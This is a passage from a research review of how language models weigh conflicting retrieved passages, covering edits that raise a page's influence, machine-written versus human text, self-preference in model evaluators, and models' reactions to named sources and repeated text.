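| Perplexity | Small, and different from model to model |
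| Longest run of words shared with the question | Positive but fairly weak |
| TAS-B similarity to the question | Strong, except in GPT-4 |

GPT-4's exception is weak evidence either way, because the researchers had only 38 excerpts for it, compared with 242 to 334 for each of the other four models. They could easily have missed a real correlation with so few. GPT-4 was the most capable of the five, so the exception could still mean that better models rely less on similarity.

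The correlation in the other four models is more striking because every excerpt had already been found through a Google search and passed a similarity threshold. All the excerpts were on the subject, but the models still tended to favour the closest matches.

The researchers also asked models to rate the credibility of each excerpt from one to five, without showing them a competing excerpt. These ratings had little relation to the win rates, so a model's credibility rating for a page is a poor guide to whether the page will sway its answer.

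### Editing the pages

The next experiment changed the pages themselves. Claude Instant made most of the edits, and the rest were fixed phrases. The last column of the table gives the average number of words in the longest run that the edited text shares with the question.

| Edit | Change to the page | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|
| Question prefix | Opens with "The following text is about the question:" and the question | 6.89 |
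| Rewrite for relevance | Stresses the sentences that answer the question and adds its keywords | 5.08 |
| Single sentence | Adds a sentence that makes the page's answer obvious | 3.64 |
| Keywords | Adds sentences with words related to the question | 2.47 |
| More information | Adds six sentences on the general topic | 2.46 |
| Contact details | Adds the name and phone number of an invented author | 2.41 |
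| Scientific references | Adds references to scientific sources | 2.38 |
| Confident rewrite | Makes every sentence sound certain | 2.17 |
| Objective rewrite | Makes the tone more neutral | 2.15 |
| Technical rewrite | Uses technical language | 1.97 |

The first four edits target relevance and raised win rates substantially. The other six target style or signs of credibility that matter to people, and their effects ranged from neutral to negative.

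The researchers compared all of these effects with that of a control edit, which added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the page. Any edit may shift a win rate slightly for reasons unrelated to its purpose, such as changing how the page ends. The control measures the size of this shift using words that are irrelevant to the question and barely affect the style. Another edit's effect can be credited to its content only if it raises the win rate more than the control does.

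The control suits the question prefix because both add a short fixed phrase and leave the original text alone. It is less suitable for the rewrites, in which Claude replaced much of the wording, and a neutral paraphrase by Claude would have been a fairer comparison.

The last column also suggests another explanation for some of the negative results. Adding contact details leaves the page's own text unchanged, so 2.41 is probably close to the figure for unedited pages. The confident, objective and technical rewrites all fall below 2.41. They changed the style but also removed some of the match with the question, which may have kept their win rates down. This explanation doesn't fit the scientific references, which left the shared run almost unchanged.

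### Clearer answers and invented references

Two of the four relevance edits did more than add relevance. Claude was instructed to make the page's answer obvious in the single-sentence edit, and to emphasise the sentences that answer the question in the relevance rewrite. For a question about whether producing bottled water takes more water than the bottle holds, the added sentence could simply state that it does. With either edit, a page may have won because its position became clearer. The keyword edit isolates relevance better, though it still lets a model add whole sentences.

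That leaves the question prefix as the best evidence. It adds no facts and doesn't take a side, so it can't make the page any more likely to be right. A model that gives a page more weight because of the prefix is therefore relying on something with no value as evidence, even where a question has no agreed answer. The filtering makes it less likely that the prefix just helps the model understand a rambling page, since the model had already given the page's answer when it read the page without an opposing one.

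One weakness of the prefix result is that the researchers edited only pages that answer yes. An edit that made the model more likely to answer "Yes" for some other reason would therefore look the same as one that made the page more convincing. Repeating the question might have such an effect. Making the same edits to pages that answer no would have distinguished between the two explanations.

The other half of the conclusion, that models largely ignore signs of credibility, needs more qualification. The models saw each page without its web address. The Llama 2 data included 59 pages from government domains and 57 from educational ones, but a model could recognise them as such only if the text mentioned it. Schuster and colleagues describe the study as being about what evidence convinces models, but not whose. It tested whether models respond to signs of credibility within a text, but not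 how they respond to a reliable publisher.

Models were arguably right to ignore even the signs of reliability added within the text. Claude was told to add scientific references without changing the content, and it had no library to consult. Such references are weak evidence that a page is true, and some may not exist. The contact details belonged to an invented author. Real references on real pages could still deserve some weight, but these edits don't test whether models would give them any.

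The prompt may also have affected the results. A model told to use only the supplied text has to set aside its background knowledge, which is one of the main ways to catch a false claim. It also had to answer "Yes" or "No" when a sensible person might have said that the evidence was mixed. *MillStone* doesn't use ConflictingQA to measure how open-minded models are, because ConflictingQA's prompts "may strongly bias the response".

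*MillStone* also cites work by Aggarwal and colleagues that seems to conflict with this. They found that adding statistics and quotations to a text was highly effective in raising its rank in searches run by language models. As Wan and colleagues describe it, though, that work measured how much of a page's text appeared in a long answer, while a win rate measures which side the answer took. A vivid statistic might well get a page mentioned in an answer that disagrees with it.

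### Evidence that nobody edited

Edits that change a model's answer may not explain much about how the model treats ordinary pages. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary pages in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They paired 1,329 claims from fact-checking websites with 5,490 pieces of evidence, some from summaries in the fact-checkers' own articles and the rest from Google and Bing searches. Crowd workers judged whether each piece supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The resulting dataset is called DRUID.

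The researchers asked a model whether a claim was true, first without evidence and then with one piece of it. They recorded the probabilities of "True", "False" and "None", and scaled each change by the largest change possible in that direction:

$$\Delta P(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{P(t\mid C,E)-P(t\mid C)}{1-P(t\mid C)} & \text{if the probability of } t \text{ rises or stays level}\\[2ex]\dfrac{P(t\mid C,E)-P(t\mid C)}{P(t\mid C)} & \text{if it falls}\end{cases}$$

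Here $C$ is the claim, $E$ is the evidence and $t$ is one of the three replies. The final score is the average of the three scaled changes, after reversing the sign for replies that the evidence should make less likely. Suppose a piece of evidence refutes a claim, and the model's probability for "False" rises from 0.4 to 0.7, while "True" falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and "None" stays at 0.1. The scaled changes are 0.5, −0.6 and 0, so the score is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or about 0.37. A score of 1 means the model followed the evidence completely, and a negative score means it moved away from the evidence.

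For supporting evidence in ConflictQA, this score correlated most strongly with the share of the claim's words that the evidence repeated. ConflictQA, by Xie and colleagues, contains many model-written passages and is a different dataset from ConflictingQA. On DRUID, the score correlated only weakly with similarity. References to outside sources had little relation to the score on either dataset, which agrees with the result of Wan and colleagues and extends it to references that a model did not add.

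The source of the evidence mattered more on DRUID. Models were more likely to follow refuting evidence from a fact-checking site, although the researchers don't think the models were responding to the site's reputation. Fact-checkers tend to write assertively and address the claim directly, with several arguments. If this style explains the result, directness may matter more than shared words, which would also fit the Karachi and Rawalpindi passages.

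The DRUID results limit how far we can generalise the effect of similarity, but they don't refute the prefix experiment. The models read one piece of evidence at a time, so they never had to choose between passages. Most of the evidence came from the top of a relevance ranking, which reduces variation and makes correlations harder to detect. The tests also covered only two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. Adding the question to a page may still make a model more likely to follow it over a competing page, even though overlap explains little about which unaltered pages a model follows.

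### Why a close match might win

The simplest explanation is that a passage that closely matches the question is easier to use. If the passage says "Smith designed the bridge", the model only has to copy a name. If it instead describes the crossing as "the work of Smith", the model must work out that the crossing is the bridge and that "the work of" means "designed by". No experiment described so far separates this ease of extraction from a preference for shared words.

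Language models may plausibly favor passages that closely match the question because of how they process text. In attention, a model computes dot products between lists of numbers for different tokens, and the results determine how much one token draws on another. A retriever uses the same operation to compare a question with a passage. *UNREAL* (2026) applies this similarity by averaging a model's attention vectors over the question and over each chunk of a long document, then scoring each chunk by the dot product of the two averages. A passage that resembles the question might therefore gain influence before the model has assessed whether it is true.

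Experiments with distracting text support part of this account. *UNREAL* reports a test in which the passage with the answer was always present and only the surrounding text changed. Distractors picked by a retriever lowered scores more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew as the researchers added more text. A passage that looks relevant can therefore lower scores even when the model also has the passage with the answer.

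*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) varied whether distractors shared the topic, structure or names of the correct passage, using 300 records and a fixed length of about 20,000 tokens. Distractors with the same structure reduced accuracy more than those with nearly the same names. Word overlap is therefore a crude measure of what makes a passage compete with the correct one. The title attributes the drop in accuracy to attention, but the experiment did not measure attention scores, so that explanation remains untested.

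A second explanation lies in how models are trained to follow instructions. Some training examples include a text that contains the answer. If that text usually resembles the question, the model may learn to treat resemblance as a sign that it should follow a text. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) tested when this habit appears by studying small Llama and OLMo models, with one to eight billion parameters, at successive stages of training.

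Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the model answered according to the supplied text has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. A value of 0.5 means that similarity makes no difference. This value rose in all the models during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. The models also came to favour text with low perplexity. In the model that the researchers followed step by step, accuracy did not improve as the preference for similar text grew.

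The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It returned the smallest Llama model's sensitivity to word overlap to about its level before fine-tuning, but increased the sensitivity of the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this to the training data. In the larger model's data, average overlap was 0.031 higher for preferred answers than for rejected ones, about four times the difference in the smaller model's data. A further stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, mostly did not change the direction of these effects.

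The training explanation has the most direct support of those discussed here, since the researchers observed the sensitivity as it formed. The role of the preference data is less certain because the two Llama models differ in size as well as data, and nobody trained the same model twice with only the overlap changed. The pattern was also less consistent on DRUID than on the two question-answering datasets. Still, if this account is right, a developer could reduce a model's reliance on similarity by balancing the preference data, and the extent of that reliance would depend on choices that outsiders rarely see.

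### Newer models and models that reason first

The five models in the ConflictingQA experiments date from 2023, and newer ones may well behave differently. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, on 500 invented scenarios. In a typical scenario, two sources give different reports, and the text describes how often each source's earlier reports were correct. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it supported. They then swapped the two records to see whether the model changed which report it supported.

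They also varied the quality of the evidence, meaning whether a record fully identifies the thing in dispute. In the weaker version, part of the identifier is missing, so the record may concern something else. This is the closest the design comes to testing relevance. The table gives results for six of the models. The first column shows the percentage of correct answers, and the other two show how many percentage points the change shifted the models' choices.

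| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of exchanging records | Effect of evidence quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 7.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had the better record, while Qwen3.8-27B ignored the records, though both models could almost always tell which record was better. The claim that language models neglect credibility is therefore true of only some current models. The credibility ratings in the ConflictingQA study had already suggested that a model's choice of answer can fail to follow its assessment of a source, and these figures show this much more clearly.

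Doubt about whether the evidence concerned the right thing had a small effect in all six models. Relevance may still matter, because a missing identifier is a much weaker sign of irrelevance than a passage that doesn't resemble the question. Both reports in each scenario addressed the same dispute in similar terms, so the benchmark didn't test whether models would choose a close match from a poor source over a loose match from a good one. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that when written summaries, figures and forecasts conflicted, models followed the most recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about reliability.

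A model that reasons before it answers could behave differently, because it can compare the passages instead of relying on the easier one. In a related test, *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave three Qwen models the same coin-toss evidence as either a full record or a short summary, and estimated from their answers how many tosses each version counted for. When the models answered immediately, a full record of 64 tosses counted for between 17 and 30 tosses, and a summary of it for between 16 and 107. When they reasoned first, both counted for between 58 and 67, close to the correct 64.

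When the models reasoned, the form of the evidence no longer affected how much weight they gave it. Reasoning might also make models less influenced by a passage that merely echoes the question. However, coin tosses are a favourable case because a model can count them. When told only the rate of heads, without the number of tosses, the reasoning models gave it the weight of between three and nine observations. Most claims on web pages are closer to that bare statement than to a list of tosses.

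## Whether machine authorship matters once content is held constant

In an unlabelled passage, authorship can only affect a reader through the words. Some of the resulting differences help any reader, such as stating the answer in full. Others, such as frequent use of certain phrases, have nothing to do with whether the passage is true or answers the question. The causal question is whether readers still favour machine-written text when only differences of the second kind remain.

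An ideal comparison would have a person and a model each write a passage from the same notes, with the same length, facts and answer. The model being tested would read both passages, in both orders. To find out which passage it followed, researchers would put a false answer in one, then repeat the test with the false answer in the other.

The two passages would still differ in some ways. For instance, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that machine-written passages on MS MARCO had rarer words than their human counterparts, along with the usual lower perplexity. Such differences don't invalidate the comparison, because they are effects of machine authorship. But if readers favoured the machine version, finding out which difference was responsible would take more tests.

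### The same pages in fourteen versions

Ross and colleagues kept the facts nearly constant by starting from the same documents. They used 2,391 questions from KILT-NQ, a version of Natural Questions that records which Wikipedia pages contain each answer. A retriever supplied five pages per question. For the 933 questions where none of the five was a recorded answer page, they put one in fifth place. Every reader had a page with the answer, so differences in the scores could not come from the search.

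The researchers then ran the test with the pages in fourteen forms. One was the original text. For five others, programs selected or deleted parts of it, leaving only human-written words. For the last eight, two language models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, each rewrote the pages in four ways. For every form, they also measured answer retention, the share of answer pages that still contained an accepted answer. Another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, judged both retention and the readers' answers.

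In the table, length and retention are percentages, and the last four columns give each reader's percentage of correct answers. The readers were Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral-Nemo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Form of the pages | Length | Retention | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 98.6 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 | 80.0 |
| Extract chosen by keywords | 3.6 | 52.8 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 60.3 | 58.9 |
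| Extract chosen by a neural ranker | 3.5 | 74.3 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| Half the text, most relevant sentences | 51.3 | 96.9 | 79.9 | 79.3 | 76.0 | 78.3 |
| Half the text, chosen word by word | 47.0 | 98.5 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 77.6 |
| Half the text, least predictable sentences | 51.3 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 67.3 | 71.0 | 68.8 |
| Section summaries by Gemma | 43.5 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 77.9 | 78.7 |
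| Section summaries by Llama | 28.1 | 94.4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 70.6 |
| Short summary for the question by Gemma | 3.4 | 95.7 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Short summary for the question by Llama | 1.7 | 95.2 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 75.5 | 80.7 |
| Paraphrase by Gemma | 103.3 | 98.9 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| Paraphrase by Llama | 105.3 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| List of facts by Gemma | 119.0 | 98.8 | 81.1 | 80.0 | 73.6 | 80.3 |
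| List of facts by Llama | 121.2 | 98.6 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 72.4 | 80.1 |

The paraphrases come closest to the ideal comparison, since they change the author and the wording but keep the content and roughly the length. With Llama's paraphrases, the Qwen, Gemma and Llama readers all scored within 0.2 points of their results on the human text. Mistral scored 3.1 points higher with Gemma's paraphrases, which is statistically significant, and 0.9 points higher with Llama's, which is not. Machine authorship alone can't explain Mistral's gain, since it was significant with only one model's paraphrases.

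Ross and colleagues conclude that accuracy depended mainly on whether a text kept the answer, and that apparent preferences for machine rewriting followed from this. Among the shortest versions, Qwen scored 80.8% with Llama's summaries and 60.7% with the keyword extracts, which consist of human sentences, but the summaries kept the answer 95.2% of the time and the extracts only 52.8%. Human text did well when it kept the answer, as in the two half-length versions with retention above 96%, which came within three points of Gemma's section summaries for the Qwen, Gemma and Llama readers.

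Ross and colleagues also tested whether readers preferred text from their own model family. All four readers scored higher with Gemma's section summaries than with Llama's, and Gemma's kept the answer more often. The Llama reader scored 8.1 points lower with its own family's summaries than with Gemma's, while the others scored 1.4 to 2.3 points lower with Llama's. With the short summaries, which kept the answer about equally often, three readers, including the Gemma reader, did better with Llama's version. Ross and colleagues don't know what made these summaries better, but a preference for the reader's own family would have produced a different pattern.

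Answer retention doesn't fully explain the changes in accuracy. Deleting words one by one left the text incoherent but kept the answer almost as often as the original did, yet the Gemma reader still lost 4.2 points. The keyword extracts cut retention by 46 points but Qwen's accuracy by only 21, because readers could also draw on memory or on another page that mentioned the answer. The retention measure is also rather lenient. The judge checked whether an accepted answer appeared in the page, so a page that mentioned the right name in an unrelated sentence would pass.

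Ross and colleagues did not set retention directly either; it varied as a side effect of each method. Wording and structure made little difference among the versions that kept nearly every answer, but in the versions that lost many answers, their effect can't be separated from that of the missing answers. The evidence also comes from small reader models and from questions whose answer is a single fact on a single page.

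The biggest limit on what these results show about authorship is that the five pages in a run were all human-written or all machine-written, so no reader had to choose between the two. A reader with a strong preference for machine prose could therefore score the same in both conditions. The researchers also didn't test a false machine passage against a true human one. Their results show that machine wording doesn't make an answer easier to find, but not whether a reader would favor that wording when passages disagree.

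### Moving the false answer from one author to the other

To compare human and machine text directly, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B paraphrase 1,000 human-written passages each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The models also generated a plausible wrong answer to each question. The researchers substituted it for the right answer to produce a true and a false version of every human passage and every paraphrase.

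A reader model then answered from two passages with conflicting answers, one written by a human and the other paraphrased by the model itself. The table shows how often the model chose the correct answer.

| Reader and questions | Human passage true, own passage false | Own passage true, human passage false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | 68.7 | 69.3 |
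| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| Llama 2, MS MARCO | 67.3 | 68.0 |

The two columns differ by less than one point in every row, whereas a reader that favoured its own text would score much higher in the right-hand column. If the remaining answers all followed the false passage, GPT-3.5 followed its own text on Natural Questions 29.7% of the time when that text was false and 70.9% when it was true, an average of 50.3%. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, where GPT-3.5 read passages it had written from scratch, the two figures corresponding to this row were 15% and 92%.

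The paraphrases still looked like machine text by the usual measure, perplexity. On Natural Questions, the human passages averaged 36.1, GPT-3.5's paraphrases 24.7, and Llama 2's 19.4. Low perplexity evidently wasn't enough to make a reader follow a passage.

A separate table in the paper leaves open the possibility that models slightly prefer their own text. They chose their own passage over a human one between 45% and 58% of the time, with GPT-3.5 at the upper end. The order of the passages mattered more. When GPT-3.5 compared its own text with human text, it picked whichever came first 64% of the time on Natural Questions and 68% on MS MARCO.

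Chen and colleagues interpret their results as a preference for factual accuracy that outweighs any preference for a model's own writing. The 2025 conference version narrowed the claim by adding "fact-centric" to the title. But a model needs some clue to which passage is true, such as its memory of the answer. The researchers asked each model every question five times without documents. On questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong all five times, it chose the true passage in only about 59% of cases on both datasets.

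The false passages may also have contained clues that they were false. The researchers made them by replacing only one phrase, and Xie and colleagues had found that passages altered this way persuade models less than passages written to support the wrong answer. Llama 2 chose the true passage 75% of the time on Natural Questions even when it had never answered the question correctly, which suggests that something in the text revealed which answer was false. The comparison between human and machine authorship still holds, because both kinds of passage were altered in the same way. The claim that models favor accurate passages is weaker, since a false web page would normally be consistent with its own mistake.

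### The same passages under two instructions

Chen and colleagues also had the models rate single passages from one to five, using one prompt to rate a passage's quality and another to rate its suitability for answering the question. The second prompt imitates a step in some RAG systems where a model re-ranks search results before the reader sees them. Since both prompts used the same passages, any change in the ratings comes from the instruction.

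GPT-3.5 rated the quality of human passages from Natural Questions at 4.00 on average, its own paraphrases at 4.13 and Llama 2's at 4.19. It thus favoured machine text, but not its own in particular. When it rated suitability instead, the gaps shrank to less than 0.1 and were no longer statistically significant. The change was clearer when its own passage was false and the human one true. It then rated the false passage higher for quality (4.09 to 4.00) but lower for suitability (3.00 to 3.27).

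A factual task did not remove Llama 2's preference for its own text. On Natural Questions, its preference for its own true paraphrases more than doubled under the suitability prompt, from 0.24 points to 0.56, and it rated its own false passages above true human ones, 3.31 to 2.90. On MS MARCO, the preference for true paraphrases fell from 0.37 to 0.23. In the reading test, however, the same model mostly followed the true human passage. A system that uses such a model to re-rank search results could therefore discard the human page before it reaches a reader model that would have followed it.

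### Choices with no right answer

The quality prompt resembles many tasks in which people ask a model to recommend something. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, studied three such tasks, in which five models each chose between two products, two academic papers or two films. The two options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a language model. Each pair appeared in both orders.

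How well this method held the content constant depends on the task. For 109 products, GPT-4 turned the seller's description into a plain list of features, and a model wrote a new description from the list. For 100 papers, a model wrote an abstract from the full text and was told to match the length of the original. For 250 films, the models received only the title and year and had to write the plot summary from memory, so these summaries may differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

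To test whether the machine descriptions were simply better, the researchers had 13 research assistants make the same choices without knowing who wrote what. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the machine-written description.

| Task | GPT-4 wrote: models chose it | GPT-4 wrote: people chose it | GPT-3.5 wrote: models chose it | GPT-3.5 wrote: people chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
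| Products | 89 | 36 | 66 | 29 |
| Papers | 78 | 61 | 60 | 49 |
| Films | 70 | 58 | 56 | 57 |

Products show by far the largest gap, and they also have a benchmark that doesn't depend on people. Both descriptions are of the same item, so a chooser that cared only about the item would pick each about half the time. The models picked GPT-4's descriptions 39 percentage points more often than that, and the human assistants picked them 14 points less often, so neither group was neutral. With papers and films, people mostly shared the models' preference for GPT-4's text, so part of that preference may have been a response to better writing.

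The human figures are rough, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. Only six assistants worked on each task, and they could answer that they had no preference. The preprint of the study (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) included those answers in the total. For GPT-3.5's product descriptions, 94 of 322 responses (29%) favoured the machine text, or 34% if "no preference" is excluded. Excluding those answers is fairer because the models had to choose and the researchers discarded their invalid replies. This narrows the gap between humans and models a little but leaves most of it.

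Zekai Yu's published letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (2025) objected that the models may have responded to surface style, or to more polished writing, without recognising that a machine wrote it. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answered in *Reply to Yu et al* (2025) that they had included the human comparison to account for polish, and that they define the bias as how much more strongly models prefer machine text than people do. They accepted that the models might be responding to "stylistic regularities", but said that this would still be a mistake, because a buyer can learn little about a product from prose style. The two sides disagree less about the cause of the effect than about what to call it, and neither claims the experiment showed that the models recognised an author.

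### A shared taste or a preference for one's own text

If the models were responding to their own particular style, each should have favoured its own descriptions more than the other models did. The same five models did the writing and the choosing, so the data can answer this. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the published counts and separated the influences with a simple model:

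$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+e_{ij}$$

$y_{ij}$ is the share of trials in which model $j$ chose the text by model $i$ over the human text, and $\mu$ is a baseline. $a_i$ measures how attractive model $i$'s writing is to all models, and $b_j$ measures how much model $j$ prefers machine text in general. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own writing and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is a model's extra preference for its own text. The last term is noise.

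$\gamma$ was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers, 5.4 for films and 1.9 for all three together, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6 for the combined figure. Żatuchin reassigned which model counted as "self" in all 120 possible ways to see how easily chance could produce such a result. Seventeen of these gave a combined preference at least as large. The study would very probably have detected a true preference of five points, but one of two or three can't be ruled out. All five models, by contrast, chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and says the question bears on its business, though anyone can recompute the figures from the public counts.

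*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is the best-known evidence for the opposite view. The study used 2,000 news articles, each with a human summary and summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. A model saw two summaries of an article and had to say, in separate requests, which was better and which it had written. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly when a human had written the alternative. GPT-4 told its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy.

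To test whether recognising their own text makes models prefer it, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models that recognised their text best also favoured it most. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, showed the same relationship. They call this initial evidence, not proof. Training a model to pick its own summary in answer to one question could, for example, make it pick the same summary in answer to a similar question, even if it doesn't judge that summary to be better.

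The study also didn't hold content constant. A person and a model summarising the same article may select different facts, and nobody scored the summaries for quality. The researchers do argue indirectly that some of the preference is unjustified. When two models compare their summaries of the same articles, their self-preference scores add up to more than one, so each model must prefer its own summary on some articles. If those summaries differ in quality, at least one of the models is wrong. However, individual choices are noisy because they depend partly on the order of the summaries. Swapping the order changed which summary the model preferred in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2.

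Later studies, which Żatuchin surveys, mostly weaken the case for a general preference of this kind. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of equal quality and found eight that favoured their own text and nine that disfavoured it. Two other studies found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. Some of the preference may also be justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found, in Żatuchin's summary, that strong models judging tasks with checkable answers mostly prefer their own answers because those answers are right.

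### What could reconcile the results

Machine text had a large advantage when models chose between products, but none when they used paraphrased passages to answer factual questions. The difference in task is one likely reason, and Chen and colleagues tested this directly by changing the instruction while keeping the same passages. GPT-3.5's results fit this explanation, but Llama 2's did so on only one of two datasets. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on a newer model.

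A closely related explanation is that some questions have a correct answer, which gives a model something to judge by other than style. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Żatuchin cites a study by Guey and Bougault in which a program checked whether each answer was valid. The study found no self-preference in four model families, though it could have missed effects smaller than 13 points. A more direct test would reuse the product descriptions of Laurito and colleagues but ask a question with a definite answer, such as which of two lamps takes a particular bulb. If the machine-written descriptions lost their advantage, the lack of a right answer would explain the original preference.

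Disagreement between passages can't fully explain why the model favored generated text in the earlier conflict experiment. Chen and colleagues' passages also disagreed, yet whether a human or a model wrote them made almost no difference. A better way to distinguish the experiments is by how the model produced its passages. In the earlier experiment, it wrote them for the question, while in Chen and colleagues' experiment, it paraphrased human originals and kept their order and emphasis.

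GPT-3.5's strong preference for passages written from a question and its answer is weaker support for this than it appears. Both passages in each pair gave the same correct answer, so the researchers couldn't infer from the reply which one the model had used. They asked the model, and its report of what it relied on may be wrong. Ross and colleagues' short summaries, also written for the question, brought no significant gain over the original pages for the Qwen, Gemma and Llama readers. But those summaries competed only with each other, so they may still have an advantage over ordinary pages.

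Writing to answer the question doesn't explain the product results, because the sellers and the models were both describing an item. Style is the more plausible cause, and researchers have tested it in the related task of grading answers. According to Żatuchin, one group found that rewriting both answers in a single style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Wataoka and colleagues found that models score low-perplexity text higher, whoever wrote it. A preference for low perplexity would favour predictable text by a person over unpredictable text by a machine.

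Research on factual questions still lacks a comparison between a false passage that a model writes freely for a question and an equally complete and direct true passage that a person writes for the same question. If readers followed the false machine passage as often as they did against blocks of Wikipedia in the earlier conflict experiment, something in machine prose would have to explain the preference. If they followed it no more often than they followed the false paraphrases of Chen and colleagues, any writer who addressed the question directly would have the same advantage.

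## What models do when told who the source is

In most of the experiments described so far, the prompt did not identify who had written or published each passage. A system can supply that information by adding a line such as "Source: Civil Registry" above each passage. The line can help, since a registry is more likely than a stranger to have someone's correct date of birth. But the model then has to judge the source from its name or from other information in the prompt.

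### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues measured how much a source's name changes a model's answer. They invented both the facts and the newspapers because, with real ones, they could not have separated the effect of the name from what the model had learned in training. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, each described in a table, and made copies of the tables in which one entry had a different but plausible value. In one table, for example, Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986, and in its copy she was born on 14 August 1987.

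This produced 7,440 conflicting pairs. When the tables had no sources, the models picked the altered value 48.7% to 53.6% of the time, so neither version was much more believable than the other. The tables also contain no prose, which removes the differences in style, completeness and directness that complicate other experiments.

The researchers then attributed the tables to four types of source. Government agencies had names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", and newspapers combined a typical American title with an invented town. There were also social media users, such as @GrantedMortal7505, and people with common first and last names. The model saw two conflicting tables and a question, and had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter, and calculated its source preference:

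$$\mathrm{SP}=P(A\mid C')-P(A\mid C)$$

$C$ is the prompt without sources, and $C'$ is the same prompt with one source named for table A and another for table B. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 without sources, and 0.75 when table A is attributed to the registry and table B to a social media user. Its source preference is the difference, 20 percentage points in favour of the registry. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference the model already had for that date or that position in the prompt. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, then averaged over all pairs.

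The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All 13 preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Their rankings of the four source types were also consistent. A model that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to social media users always preferred government to social media users. The researchers combined the 13 rankings by treating each as a ballot in an election. Government came first and newspapers second, ahead of individual people and social media users. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

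All the models also tended to side with the more popular source, whether that was the newspaper with the larger circulation or the user with more followers. The preference for larger circulation disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just responding to a large number. A person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

Models' answers to direct questions about credibility only partly predicted these choices. The researchers asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without showing any tables, and compared the answers with the models' behaviour in 195 combinations of model and contrast. The stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger in 139 combinations, and in the opposite direction in 38.

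The models also seldom declined to answer. Two unsourced tables that contradict each other give no basis for a choice, so "Can't be answered" is the correct reply. When the researchers added that option, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%. Adding sources made little difference for most models, and the ranking of source types stayed almost the same.

### Repetition against credibility

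The preference for government sources was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. The last column gives the average change in source preference, in points, compared with one table on each side.

| Social media side | What it adds | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | A second user and a second copy | 33.90 |
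| Two users named above a single table | A second user | 6.17 |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | A second copy | 30.04 |

Every model switched to the social media version in the first and third arrangements but stayed with the government's version in the second. A second user who agrees is at least weak evidence, unless one user copied the other, whereas a second copy from the same user adds no evidence. The models responded strongly to the copy and hardly at all to the second user, so repeated text probably explains most of their apparent tendency to follow the majority in the first arrangement.

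Most models even preferred an unsourced table that appeared twice to a sourced table that appeared once. This preference for repetition was stronger when neither table had a source, so naming a source does weaken it somewhat. People make a similar error, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

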